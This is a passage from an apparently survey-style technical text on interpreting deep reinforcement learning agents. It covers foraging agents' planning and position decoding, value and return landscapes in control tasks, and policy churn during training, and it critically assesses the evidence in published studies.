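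They trained the agent with PPO for 3 billion steps. Its memory is a recurrent layer of 512 units, which feeds both the actor and the critic. Partway through training, they removed 90% of the recurrent network's weights, because connections in brains are also sparse. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

They also gave the network a second task besides earning reward. At every step it estimates its position relative to where it started, and training reduces the squared error of the estimate:

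$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

Here p̂ₜ is the network's estimate of the agent's true position, pₜ. This is called an auxiliary loss. The agent never observes its true position, but the training program uses it to correct the network. Many animals track their position in a similar way, which biologists call path integration.

### Paths through a new arena

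Simmons-Edler and colleagues first plotted the agents' paths. In a new arena, a trained agent walked in loops that began and ended near its starting point. The loops grew longer and pointed in new directions until they covered most of the arena. After that, the agent mostly walked directly between food patches it had already found, though it still explored a little.

The study measured how widely an agent roams by the entropy of its positions, calculated from the share of time it spends on each square. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that never leaves one square has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among 64 squares has an entropy of 6.

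An algorithm also sorted each agent's movements into three types, based on step sizes and turning angles over seven steps. Short-range movement was common near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. The algorithm had no information about food or predators, so these associations are better evidence than a researcher's impression of a path.

The loops resemble the paths of desert ants that have lost their nest and of bees on their first flights, though this comparison was made by eye from a few example paths. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) makes a more exact comparison in a 3D environment where foraging theory gives an optimal solution. Its agents came close to that solution once the researchers accounted for the discounting of later rewards.

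Two experiments modified the agents to test explanations of their behavior. Agents without a recurrent layer got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so memory matters for survival. Agents that couldn't harm predators moved similarly to normal agents and lived about as long, which suggests that normal agents survive mainly by avoiding predators rather than fighting them.

The researchers tried three limits on the number of cows and picked 108 because competent agents then both left patches and returned to them. This behaviour is therefore partly a product of the setting they picked and is unsurprising, but which patches the agents choose is more interesting.

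### A sudden change during training

Early in training, agents stayed near the starting point for long periods, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". At around 20,000 PPO iterations, the agents abruptly began to travel much further, make tools far more often, and balance food and water better. Their defence against predators then improved gradually. According to the researchers, the reward curve shows these changes only in part.

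Each iteration uses 64 steps from each of 1,024 copies of the game, so the change came after about 1.3 billion steps, a little under halfway through training. The standard settings also prune 90% of the recurrent weights at iteration 20,000. The researchers interpret the change as the agent acquiring higher-level strategies, but the pruning may have caused it or affected its timing. They report similar learning curves for pruned and unpruned agents, so pruning probably had no large effect on the score, but it could still have affected behaviour. Plotting the same measures for unpruned agents would show whether it did. The researchers also saved their measurements only every 2,048 iterations, too infrequently to show how the policy changed from one update to the next.

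### Agents that see only what is in front of them

In another variant, agents saw only the rows in front of them, as animals with forward-facing eyes do. These agents learned faster at first and ended with scores similar to those of the standard agents. They began travelling long distances earlier in training and often searched small areas more densely. The researchers present this as a case where major differences in behaviour are not apparent from final performance.

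The evidence doesn't quite show that. The behavioural measurements for the forward-looking agents cover only early and middle training, when the reward curves also differed. The two kinds of agent may have behaved more alike once their scores were similar. The curves also average only five runs, which Patterson and colleagues consider almost never enough for strong claims.

Pruning provides a better example of a difference that doesn't show up in the scores. Pruned and unpruned agents performed about equally well, but the researchers could decode an agent's position more accurately from the pruned networks. This difference in representation doesn't show that the agents used different strategies.

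### Which patch the agent returns to

To study the agents' choices, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a generalised linear model (GLM), a kind of regression that neuroscientists often use to relate an animal's decisions to its experience. Theirs is a logistic regression, like the one that predicted whether the maze agent would go to the cheese. It estimates the probability that the agent chooses a patch from seven facts about the patch's history:

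$$P(\text{chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_7 x_7)}}$$

A further term allows for differences between the five agents. The researchers fitted the model to 7,978 cases, with these results:

| Fact about the patch | Coefficient | Effect on the chance of a return |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | Lower |
| Number of cows seen there | +0.531 | Higher |
| Error in the agent's position estimate there | +0.095 | Higher |
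| Encounters with predators there | −0.093 | Lower |
| Amount eaten there before | −0.080 | Lower |
| Length of earlier stays | −0.064 | Lower |
| Amount drunk there | +0.007 | No detectable effect |

A coefficient of 0.531 means that a one-unit increase in the predictor multiplies the odds by about 1.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 63%. The researchers call the first predictor "recency" and say that agents prefer patches they visited recently, so its negative coefficient makes sense if the predictor measures time since the last visit. They also describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient for that predictor in their table is negative.

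Most of the signs are sensible, since an agent should prefer patches with many cows, avoid predators, and stay away from patches where it has just eaten the food. The preference for patches with a high position error is harder to explain. The researchers suggest the agent may go there to reduce its uncertainty. But it never sees its true position, so it can't observe this error directly, and the error may simply be larger far from the starting point. In their 2026 post, they say only some runs showed this preference.

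The model also predicts the choices poorly. Its reported fit implies that it typically assigned a probability of about 0.53 to the choice the agent made, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The agents' choices are therefore related to these facts, but the facts explain only a small part of them.

The researchers' definition of a choice is also a problem. Each time the agent eats in a patch, they treat the situation 50 steps earlier as the moment of decision, so the chosen patch must be within 50 steps of the agent. Patches the agent has just left are usually nearby, so even an agent that wandered without memory would tend to "choose" recently visited patches. It would also tend to choose patches with many cows, because it can't eat where there are none. These two tendencies are the largest effects in the table, and the predictors don't include distance.

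Fitting the same model to agents without memory would show how much of the pattern comes from this definition. It would be even better to run an experiment, removing the cows from one of two equally distant patches before the agent's first visit and seeing which patch it later returns to from out of sight.

### Reading positions 50 steps away

The third method looks inside the network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the 512 activations hₜ at each step and trained linear decoders, which are probes that output numbers instead of labels. Each decoder estimates two coordinates:

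$$f(h_t) = A h_t + b$$

where A is a table of 2 × 512 weights. They trained a separate decoder for each time offset Δt, so one might estimate where the agent will be in 20 steps and another where it was 50 steps ago. They used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i \lVert Y^i_{t+\Delta t} - f(h^i_t) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

Y is the true answer and α sets the size of the penalty. Some units stay silent for whole episodes, and without a penalty their weights could take any value. The researchers trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest.

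The decoders estimated the agent's position relative to the starting point better than chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future. They became more accurate as the agent trained, and one decoder worked across many arenas. Skilled agents ate about once every 95 steps, so the decoders could predict position roughly as far ahead as the next meal. The 2026 post says that agents plan their returns to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead, which is further than the published decoding results extend.

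Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge in the post that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is planning or deciding where to go moment by moment. They therefore rely on the decoders, and say that accurate predictions of the agent's future positions strongly indicate planning.

### The part that reward didn't teach

When the researchers trained agents without the auxiliary loss, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. The decoders could therefore read position from the network because the auxiliary loss had trained it to output position. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which attributes the agents' planning-like behaviour purely to emergent dynamics. The researchers also chose the weight of the auxiliary loss partly based on how well the network encoded position.

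*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) says that the ForageWorld agents required both privileged information (their true coordinates) and many copies of the game running at once to learn to forage reliably. This slightly overstates the need for coordinates, since agents trained without the auxiliary loss that uses them did worse only in large arenas. In the Forager game, a simpler mushroom-collecting task with a single stream of experience, recurrent agents did better than agents without memory but worse than simple search procedures.

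Removing the auxiliary loss also had little effect on how the agents moved. If the agents still loop and return to patches when nothing can be decoded, either these behaviours don't depend on the decodable record, or the network without the loss stores the agent's position in a form that a linear decoder can't read. Either way, the decoding results don't explain the behaviour that first suggested planning. The 2026 post says that the auxiliary loss "induces complex, animal-like behavior", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own comparison.

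Agents trained on reward alone can learn to represent their position in other environments too. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained PPO agents, without an auxiliary loss, to find a hidden goal in a maze. Many units in the recurrent layer became active in particular places. But the maze was always the same and the agents could see how far away the walls were, so their position was much easier to work out than in ForageWorld.

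### Planning or a smooth path

The auxiliary loss only teaches the network its present position, but that may be enough to explain why future positions can be decoded. Suppose an agent is 40 squares east of its starting point and usually moves about 10 squares in the next 50 steps. A decoder that predicts the agent will stay at its present position will be wrong by about 10 squares, while one that has no information about the agent and always predicts the starting point will be wrong by about 40. The first decoder is much more accurate, even though the agent may have no plan.

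Knowing the agent's current direction would improve the estimate further. If vₜ is its average movement per step, then over short periods

$$p_{t+\Delta t} \approx p_t + v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad p_{t-\Delta t} \approx p_t - v_t\,\Delta t$$

This would also explain why the researchers' decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, with less overlap at longer time offsets. The two formulas share the position pₜ and differ in the sign of the movement term, which grows with Δt, so the decoders should overlap less as Δt increases even if the network stores only the agent's present position and direction.

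The paper is not entirely clear about what the decoders predict. One passage describes the target as the displacement between the agent's present and future positions. Although simply repeating the present position would be useless for this target, knowing it would still help a decoder, because an agent at the eastern edge can only stay there or move west. Testing on the last quarter of each episode prevents a decoder from memorising neighbouring moments, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the agent's path is just as smooth in that quarter as in the rest.

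Decoders for positions relative to the agent performed no better than chance. This is some evidence against planning, because a network that represents the agent's destination would be expected to represent how far away it is. The evidence isn't decisive, since these relative coordinates rotate with the agent's body, and a linear decoder might be unable to compute them from fixed coordinates.

A better comparison would give a second decoder the agent's true position, direction and recent path, and check whether the network's activations predict anything more than that decoder does. Researchers could also compare moments when the agent is in the same place but about to go to different patches. In *Neural mechanisms of planning and memory in dynamic foraging agents*, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a claim close to this, that planning can be decoded when an agent has emptied one patch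 and is deciding on the next. Their conference abstract contains no figures to support the claim.

Liu and Borisyuk made such a comparison in a maze with a long route to the goal and a shortcut that was sometimes open. The recurrent layer's activations differed according to which route the agent was about to take, even where the two sets of positions largely overlapped, and the difference grew with training. Because better agents also receive different inputs, the researchers then gave every network the same inputs by replaying one agent's recorded actions. The difference still grew. This shows that training changes how the networks represent a route, but a network isn't choosing where to go during a replay, so its activations may reflect the direction in which the recording is taking it rather than an intention.

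None of these comparisons would show that the agent uses the information. Bush and colleagues showed that a Sokoban agent uses its decoded plan by editing the plan, which changed the agent's route, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such edit. The limitations they do list are the size of the arena, missing records of where trees, rocks and lakes were, and studying only PPO agents with shared components.

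An edit in ForageWorld would have to change the predicted future without changing the present. If A₀ decodes the present position and A₅₀ the position 50 steps ahead, a researcher could add a vector u to the activations such that

$$A_0 u = 0, \qquad A_{50} u = \delta$$

where δ is the distance and direction from the old predicted position to another patch that the agent already knows. This is only four equations for 512 activations, so there will normally be many solutions, and the researcher could compare them with random edits of the same size. If u only changed the agent's direction, the agent would turn and might walk straight past the patch. If it changed a destination, the agent should go to the patch and stop there, even when an obstacle forced it to take a detour.

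## Value and return landscapes in control tasks

In simple control tasks, such as driving a car up a hill or making a simulated robot walk, researchers can plot some of what an agent has learned as a surface. They use "landscape" for two kinds of surface. A value landscape shows one agent's estimate of the return from each state. A return landscape shows the return a policy obtains with each setting of its network's weights, so each point represents a different agent.

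### A value surface for a car on a hill

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) plot a value landscape for Mountain Car, a task with an underpowered car. They can plot the whole landscape because a state has only two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The car can accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or coast. The reward is −1 at every step until the episode ends, as Machado's lecture slides explain, so without discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of steps the agent expects to need. Sutton and Barto reverse the sign, so the highest points on the plot are the states from which the agent expects to take longest.

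Suppose the car is partway up the hill, moving just fast enough to get over the top in 20 steps. A slightly slower car at the same place will roll back and need another swing, taking 80 steps in total. The two states are almost identical, but their values are −20 and −80. This difference appears as a cliff in the value surface, at the speed below which the current attempt is predicted to fail. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plot the values of a near-optimal policy for this task and find a jump of this kind in a mostly smooth surface.

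The surface shows the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. Anyone can check them by starting the car on either side of the edge and counting the steps. Some features of the plot come from how the estimates are initialized or stored. If all the estimates start at 0, states the agent has never visited look better than those it has, because every true value is negative. DTU's *Week 11*, a university course page, attributes the grid-like pattern in its Mountain Car plot to tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the states and adds up one weight from each.

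When a state has more than two numbers, researchers can plot the value over the course of an episode, as Mnih and colleagues did for Seaquest, or keep the state fixed and vary the action. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) uses the second method for a restricted version of a pendulum-balancing task. The surface has several peaks, and an actor that can only move uphill gets stuck on one of the lower ones. A single actor is enough for the unrestricted task, which has no lower peaks where it can get stuck.

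Value landscapes computed by neural networks can be inaccurate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the value networks of agents that had learned to control simulated robots. The networks fitted their training targets well and had small errors on the state-action pairs used in training, but on held-out pairs their estimates differed from the true values by about 50%. A value landscape is therefore least reliable in states outside the training data, where someone worried about new conditions would most want to consult it.

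### How learning can separate neighbouring states

Lyle and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of poor generalisation in terms of temporal-difference (TD) learning. In TD methods such as Q-learning, an agent's target for one state depends on its own estimate for the next state. The TD error is the gap between the target and the current estimate.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, with γ = 0.9. If both value estimates are 1 too low, each state's target is 0.9 too low because it includes the discounted estimate of the other state, so the TD error is 0.1. If one estimate is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, the TD error has magnitude 1.9. The agent therefore corrects errors in the difference between the two values 19 times as fast as errors in their shared level.

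With more states, Lyle and colleagues split the error into patterns, each with a number λ. A pattern that stays the same from one state to the next has λ = 1, and one that flips its sign at every step has λ = −1. After training for a time t, each pattern has shrunk by a factor of

$$e^{-t(1 - \gamma\lambda)}$$

so the agent fits sharp differences between successive states first and the broad shape of the surface last. If it learned from complete returns instead, all the patterns would shrink at the same rate.

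A network trained this way spends its early training on targets that vary sharply from state to state, and may learn to adjust its prediction for each state separately. Lyle and colleagues use "interference" for the effect of an update at one state on predictions at others. Weak interference can make learning more stable, but it also means that the network learns little about similar states from experience in one of them.

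The formula assumes a fixed policy and a table of values, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on sharply varying targets and then on a real value function. The networks learned the values of the training states but interpolated badly between them.

Another experiment measured interference directly. For a set of states x₁ to xₙ, they performed one update on the transition from state j, obtained new weights θⱼ, and recorded how much the prediction for every state i had changed:

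$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_j}(x_i) - V_\theta(x_i)$$

The rank of the matrix A is the number of independent columns it has. In a lookup table, each update changes the value of only one state, so the rank equals the number of states. If a single weight determined all the values, every update would produce the same pattern of changes, and the rank would be one. For DQN agents on Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank started low and had risen considerably after about 5 million frames. It stayed low in agents trained without rewards, as the theory predicts.

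Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks to copy the action probabilities of finished PPO agents on Procgen games. The copies did at least as well as the originals on new levels, and significantly better in five games. This supports the explanation, since copying involves no TD learning. But the copies' targets also stayed fixed throughout training, which might help on its own.

### Drawing a slice of the return landscape

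A return landscape has one dimension for every weight in the network, so researchers draw a two-dimensional slice of it. They start from a trained policy with weights θ and choose two directions, δ and η, each of which specifies a change to every weight. They then move different distances α and β along these directions and run the resulting policy at each point:

$$f(\alpha, \beta) = R(\theta + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

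where R is the average return. The original policy is at the centre, where α and β are both 0.

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) drew such slices for PPO agents in 27 common environments. They chose random directions and rescaled them so that each unit's incoming weights changed in proportion to their size. Without this rescaling, the picture could depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output the same, but it alters how much the output changes when 0.1 is added to a weight in either layer.

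Most of their slices had 31 × 31 points, with 200,000 steps of play at each, or about 192 million steps per picture. The slice for the Atari game Solaris had 91 × 91 points, with 2 million steps at each, or about 16.6 billion in total. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) used only ten episodes per point, which takes much less computation but leaves more noise, and noise looks like rough terrain. Ilyas and colleagues found that a slice estimated from a few episodes per point was jagged, while the same slice estimated from many episodes was fairly smooth.

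In Sullivan and colleagues' pictures, easy tasks such as CartPole had large, smooth peaks. Games with rare rewards had flat plains or narrow spikes, which fits their reputation for being hard to learn. But some of the spikes may be noise, since the standard error in Montezuma's Revenge was about 65% of the average return, compared with under 1% in CartPole.

### Cliffs in the direction of training

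Training is unlikely to follow a random direction, so Sullivan and colleagues also measured returns along the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change should raise the return fastest. They estimated the gradient from a million steps of play. In some places the return stayed level or rose briefly, then fell sharply. They counted a fall as a cliff if the return dropped by at least half within a short fixed distance and the drop was at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that environment.

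To find out whether cliffs affect learning, they took 12 saved policies facing a cliff and 12 that weren't. They trained each for another 2,048 steps with A2C or PPO, ten times over, and compared the average return over 1,000 episodes before and after. The table gives the range of average changes over eight combinations of settings:

| Algorithm | Policies facing a cliff | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
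| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost return at the cliffs under every combination and nearly always gained elsewhere, so the cliffs are not just an artefact of plotting. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO is better at avoiding them, which would help to explain its success. But PPO hardly changed the return anywhere in this test, so it may have avoided the cliffs by barely changing the policy. The researchers also deliberately set some learning rates high so that the agents would reach the edge, and they say that the test doesn't show how often cliffs matter in ordinary training.

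### Noisy neighbourhoods

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single ordinary update can change the return. They used continuous control tasks, where actions are quantities such as the force at a robot's joint. The simulated robots always started in the same state, and the physics and policies were deterministic, so any change in return had to come from the weights.

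They took 600 policies from different stages of training with TD3, SAC or PPO. From each policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with a different batch of data, and ran every updated policy for up to 1,000 time steps. This gave them a distribution of returns around each policy. Many policies with similar average returns had very different distributions, and some had a long tail of very low returns.

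The average return after an update can hide occasional failures. Suppose we make ten separate updates to policy A and all ten new versions return 90. Of ten separate updates to policy B, nine return 100 and one returns 0. Both policies average 90, but the standard deviation is 0 for A and 30 for B. The interquartile mean would be higher for B (100) than for A (90). If every later version of B carried the same 10% risk, the chance of at least one failure in ten successive updates would be about 65%.

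Rahn and colleagues measure this risk with the left-tail probability:

$$\text{LTP} = P\left[0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(Y)\right]$$

where Y is the return after an update and the mode is its most common value. For policy B the mode is 100, so the measure counts returns below 50 and gives 10%. For policy A it is 0. Among the real policies, it reached roughly 10%.

To see how the failures happen, they compared pairs of policies, one successful and one failing, produced by different updates to the same original policy. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. In Walker2d, the robot fell, which ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Two SAC policies for the one-legged Hopper had similar returns but different gaits.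 The policy with the long tail of failures hopped in a curved posture that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other stayed upright.

These sharp drops are compatible with the smooth slices that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with many samples. Averaging over many episodes with randomly drawn actions smooths out sudden drops, whereas Rahn and colleagues ran each policy without randomness. The averaged surface is appropriate for estimating expected return, but it hides the rare failures that would worry a robot operator.

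The same problem arises when a trained policy runs in different episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* measures the cost of unsafe behaviour and finds that the cost in the worst tenth of episodes can be up to 10.2 times the mean. Rahn and colleagues' distributions describe the effects of changing the weights, so they don't directly show how an unchanged policy would behave after training. They suggest that a policy that withstands small updates may also handle other disturbances better, but this is a separate claim.

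Rahn and colleagues also took pairs of policies with similar returns and mixed their weights in different proportions. When the two policies came from different training runs, the mixtures usually had much lower returns than either policy. When they came from the same run, there was typically no such drop. The researchers used this finding to develop a procedure that moves a policy to a less noisy neighbourhood while keeping its return about the same. A high return therefore doesn't always require a noisy neighbourhood.

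### When the training objective and the return disagree

PPO and TRPO, an earlier algorithm of the same type, don't climb the return landscape directly. They collect data with the current policy π and adjust the weights to increase a surrogate objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The advantage A_π(s, a) is how much better action a is than the current policy's average in state s, and π_θ is the adjusted policy. Suppose the current policy chooses equally between two actions with advantages of 1 and −1, so the surrogate is 0. Raising the probability of the better action to 0.7 increases the surrogate to 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The calculation uses only states that the current policy visited, so the surrogate can rise while the return falls if the adjusted policy leads the robot to other states.

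Ilyas and colleagues compared the surrogate and return surfaces for simulated robots. The axes of each slice were the algorithm's actual update and a random direction. They estimated the return at each point from a million state-action pairs, although the algorithms normally use about 2,000 per update. Early in training, the surfaces roughly agreed. Later, the updates often raised the surrogate but lowered the return. With far more data per update, the surfaces matched much better for TRPO, but PPO's updates still led towards lower returns.

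The agents nevertheless improved overall during training, and Ilyas and colleagues leave open why. For someone inspecting an agent, a smooth surface for the training objective is poor evidence about the return.

### Four plots of a failing controller

Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, combine several views of an actor-critic agent. Their agent controls a simulated spacecraft that starts 20° away from its target orientation. Its critic estimates future cost instead of return, so lower is better. They plot:

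- the critic's loss over the critic's weights,
- the actor's loss over the actor's weights, with the final critic kept fixed,
- the actor's weights against time and TD error, and
- the TD error against the spacecraft's state.

For the two surfaces, they choose the directions in which the weights varied most during training. The critic's loss at each point is the average squared gap between its estimates J and the targets y recorded during training:

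$$L(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(J(x_t,u_t;\, w + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta) - y_t\right)^2$$

where x is the state, u the action and w the critic's weights.

Four versions of the agent trained for 100 episodes of 5,000 steps each. One was basic, and the other three added techniques for stabilising the critic. The critic's surface became smoother in some versions, and the TD error fell lower during training in the two with the most stabilising techniques. But all four failed to control the spacecraft, with their torques stuck near the limit.

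A critic can have a small TD error even when the agent is failing, because it can accurately predict the results of a bad policy. If a spacecraft tumbles forever and receives a penalty of 10 per step, with γ = 0.95, the correct estimate of its discounted future penalty is 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200. A critic that outputs 200 has a TD error of 10 + 0.95 × 200 − 200 = 0.

Liu and colleagues blame the failure on the shape of the actor's surface, which in every version was steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. They argue that this shape pushed the policy towards maximum torque, and they suggest penalising actions near the limit. The plots make this explanation plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Liu and colleagues didn't test the penalty, and none of their agents succeeded, so we can't tell from the study whether a working controller would have a different surface.

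### What a slice can miss

Each of these slices shows only two of the many directions in which the weights can change. In a network with 10,000 weights, a random direction typically has only about 1% of its length along any other given direction, so a random slice can look smooth even when a cliff lies directly in the path of training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports almost spherical peaks for PPO and SAC policies on tasks including Hopper and Walker2d, where Rahn and colleagues found sudden failures after single updates. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast shows that a rounded peak in a slice is weak evidence that there are no cliffs nearby.

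The scale of the axes also matters, since zooming out can make any slope look like a cliff. Sullivan and colleagues scaled gradient directions differently from random ones, which could exaggerate the difference between them. In one pendulum task, however, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction, a difference that scaling can't explain.

Sullivan and colleagues trained and plotted 18 new agents in each of four environments, and the surfaces for each environment looked very similar. This makes a fluke unlikely, but every plot could miss the same rare direction. Plotting along the directions of real updates is more informative than repeating the plots, and so is testing whether a plot predicts learning, as in the A2C experiment.

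Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that the loss surface doesn't always predict how well an agent learns. They trained PPO agents to control robots by setting the joints' torques, velocities or positions. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, the agents that set torques learned poorly and had a much more rugged loss surface. In a walking task, the surfaces for two types of control looked alike, although one type learned significantly better. The accuracy of the agents' gradient estimates wasn't a reliable predictor either, since the better agents in Reacher had less accurate estimates.

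Researchers can also take measurements in many directions instead of plotting the landscape, as Rahn and colleagues did with their 1,000 updates. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) makes 64 randomly altered copies of a policy and measures how large the alterations must be for half of them to fail the task. By this measure, policies trained by the evolutionary method ES had wider neighbourhoods than PPO policies. Under other definitions of failure, the ES neighbourhoods were between 2.2 and 5.7 times as wide, so the evidence that they are wider is stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

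## How policies change during training

Rahn and colleagues found that a single network update can occasionally make an agent's return collapse. Most updates hardly affect the return, but they can still change what the agent would do in many states. The agent's representations and preferred strategies also change more slowly over a whole training run. Learning curves show little of either kind of change, but researchers have measured both.

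### Policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how far a policy moves in a single update. If π is the policy before the update and π′ the policy after it, the change in state s is

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right|$$

This is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. If an agent's probabilities for two actions go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, W is 0.1. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest value, W is 1 in states where the preferred action changes and 0 elsewhere. Its average over states,

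$$\overline{W}(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\left[W(\pi, \pi' \mid s)\right]$$

is then the share of states in which the preferred action has changed, which they call policy churn. They took the states from the agent's replay buffer, the store of past experience that it trains on.

In tests of two agents on 15 Atari games, with three seeds each, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger recurrent agent. DoubleDQN uses only 32 recorded steps per update, so most of these changes are side effects in states that the update didn't use.

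DQN's preferred actions change much faster than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. DQN makes around 10 million updates, so at that rate its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times during training. These changes continue after the score has levelled off. In Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with every update when the agent was arguably already playing perfectly.

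### How a preferred action changes

Suppose an agent values two actions in some state at 1.00 and 0.99, and then trains on a different state. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximation for the side effect. If the agent trains on action a in state s, its estimate for another state and action changes by roughly

$$Q_{\theta'}(\bar{s},\bar{a}) - Q_\theta(\bar{s},\bar{a}) \approx \alpha\, \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar{s},\bar{a})^\top \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)\, \delta(s,a)$$

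where α is the step size and δ is the TD error at the state used for training. The product of the two gradients is large when both estimates depend on the same weights in the same way.

Training an agent in one state can change which action it prefers in another, even though it has learned nothing new about the second state. For example, a network with two weights might be trained with a step size of 0.01 and a TD error of 0.5. If the gradient is (1, 2) for the action being trained and (2, 1) for the second-best action in the other state, their dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The update then raises the second-best action's value by 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.02, from 0.99 to 1.01. If the best action's gradient is (2, −1), the dot product is 0 and its value stays at 1.00, so the agent now prefers the action that was second-best.

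If the old estimates were correct, taking the other action once lowers the expected return by only 0.01. But with γ = 0.99, an agent that lost 0.01 on a tenth of its steps would lose about 0.1 in total. So when heavy churn leaves the return unchanged, many of the switches must reduce it by less than 0.01, or not at all. For instance, going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up.

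Schaul and colleagues tested the role of small gaps between action values with Advantage Learning, a method that lowers the values of the worse actions. It widened the gaps and substantially reduced churn. But most switches were between actions with different effects, and adding redundant joystick actions hardly affected churn.

They also tested other possible causes by removing them. Churn stayed high when they kept the data fixed, and also when the agent learned from recorded returns instead of its own estimates. It dropped sharply only when they limited learning to a linear function. They conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state.

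### Whether churn helps or harms the agent

An agent whose preferred actions keep changing will try many different actions even if it never acts at random. Schaul and colleagues tested whether this matters in DoubleDQN, which normally takes a random action 1% of the time. When they removed the random actions after the first 2% of training, the agent still did well in many games. In another version, the agent kept its random actions but chose its other actions with a copy of the network that they refreshed only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. This removed most of the churn from its behaviour and sometimes lowered its score. When they made both changes, performance collapsed in most games.

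"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" concludes that churn is an important source of exploration. The experiment shows that the policy has to keep changing, but not that it has to change in 9% of states at each update. Refreshing the copy of the network that chose actions about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. An agent trained with Advantage Learning also managed without random actions, despite its lower churn.

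Tang and Berseth emphasise the harm from what they call the chain effect, in which errors can build on each other over many updates. In an actor-critic agent, updating the critic in some states also changes its estimates in others, which may move the actor in the wrong direction there. The actor's changes then alter the critic's next targets, because those targets depend on what the actor would do.

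PPO limits policy changes only in the states of the current batch, so training on those states can still change the policy too much in others. Suppose PPO is meant to keep each action's probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value, and an action in one state has already reached 1.15 times. If training on other states raises that probability by another 10%, it reaches 1.265 times its old value, and the update doesn't detect the violation because the state isn't in its batch.

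Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises any change in the network's output there since the previous update. For action values, the penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Q_{\text{new}}(s_i, a_i) - Q_{\text{old}}(s_i, a_i)\right]^2$$

where the sum runs over the n states and actions in the second batch, and Q_old and Q_new are the network's estimates before and after the previous update. CHAIN reduced churn in all the online algorithms they tried and usually raised the return. For PPO with networks four times the usual width, the average final return on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, rose from 3,014 to 4,917 over six seeds.

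These gains are good evidence that reducing churn can help, but weaker evidence for the chain effect. Tang and Berseth also tested CHAIN on IQL, which learns from a fixed dataset and trains its critic without using the actor, so the full cycle can't occur. Penalising churn in either network still raised IQL's average score in five of six maze tasks. CHAIN may therefore help simply by making updates less noisy.

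The two papers' findings are compatible. Ordinary training seems to produce much more churn than agents need for exploration, so a method that removes some of it can improve learning without stopping the agent from trying new actions.

### Churn and the loss of plasticity

A network can also become unable to learn, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) demonstrates this in DQN and Rainbow agents whose environment keeps changing. Eventually only a tiny fraction of the networks' units were active, which left little for further training to adjust. Changing the activation function reduced the problem.

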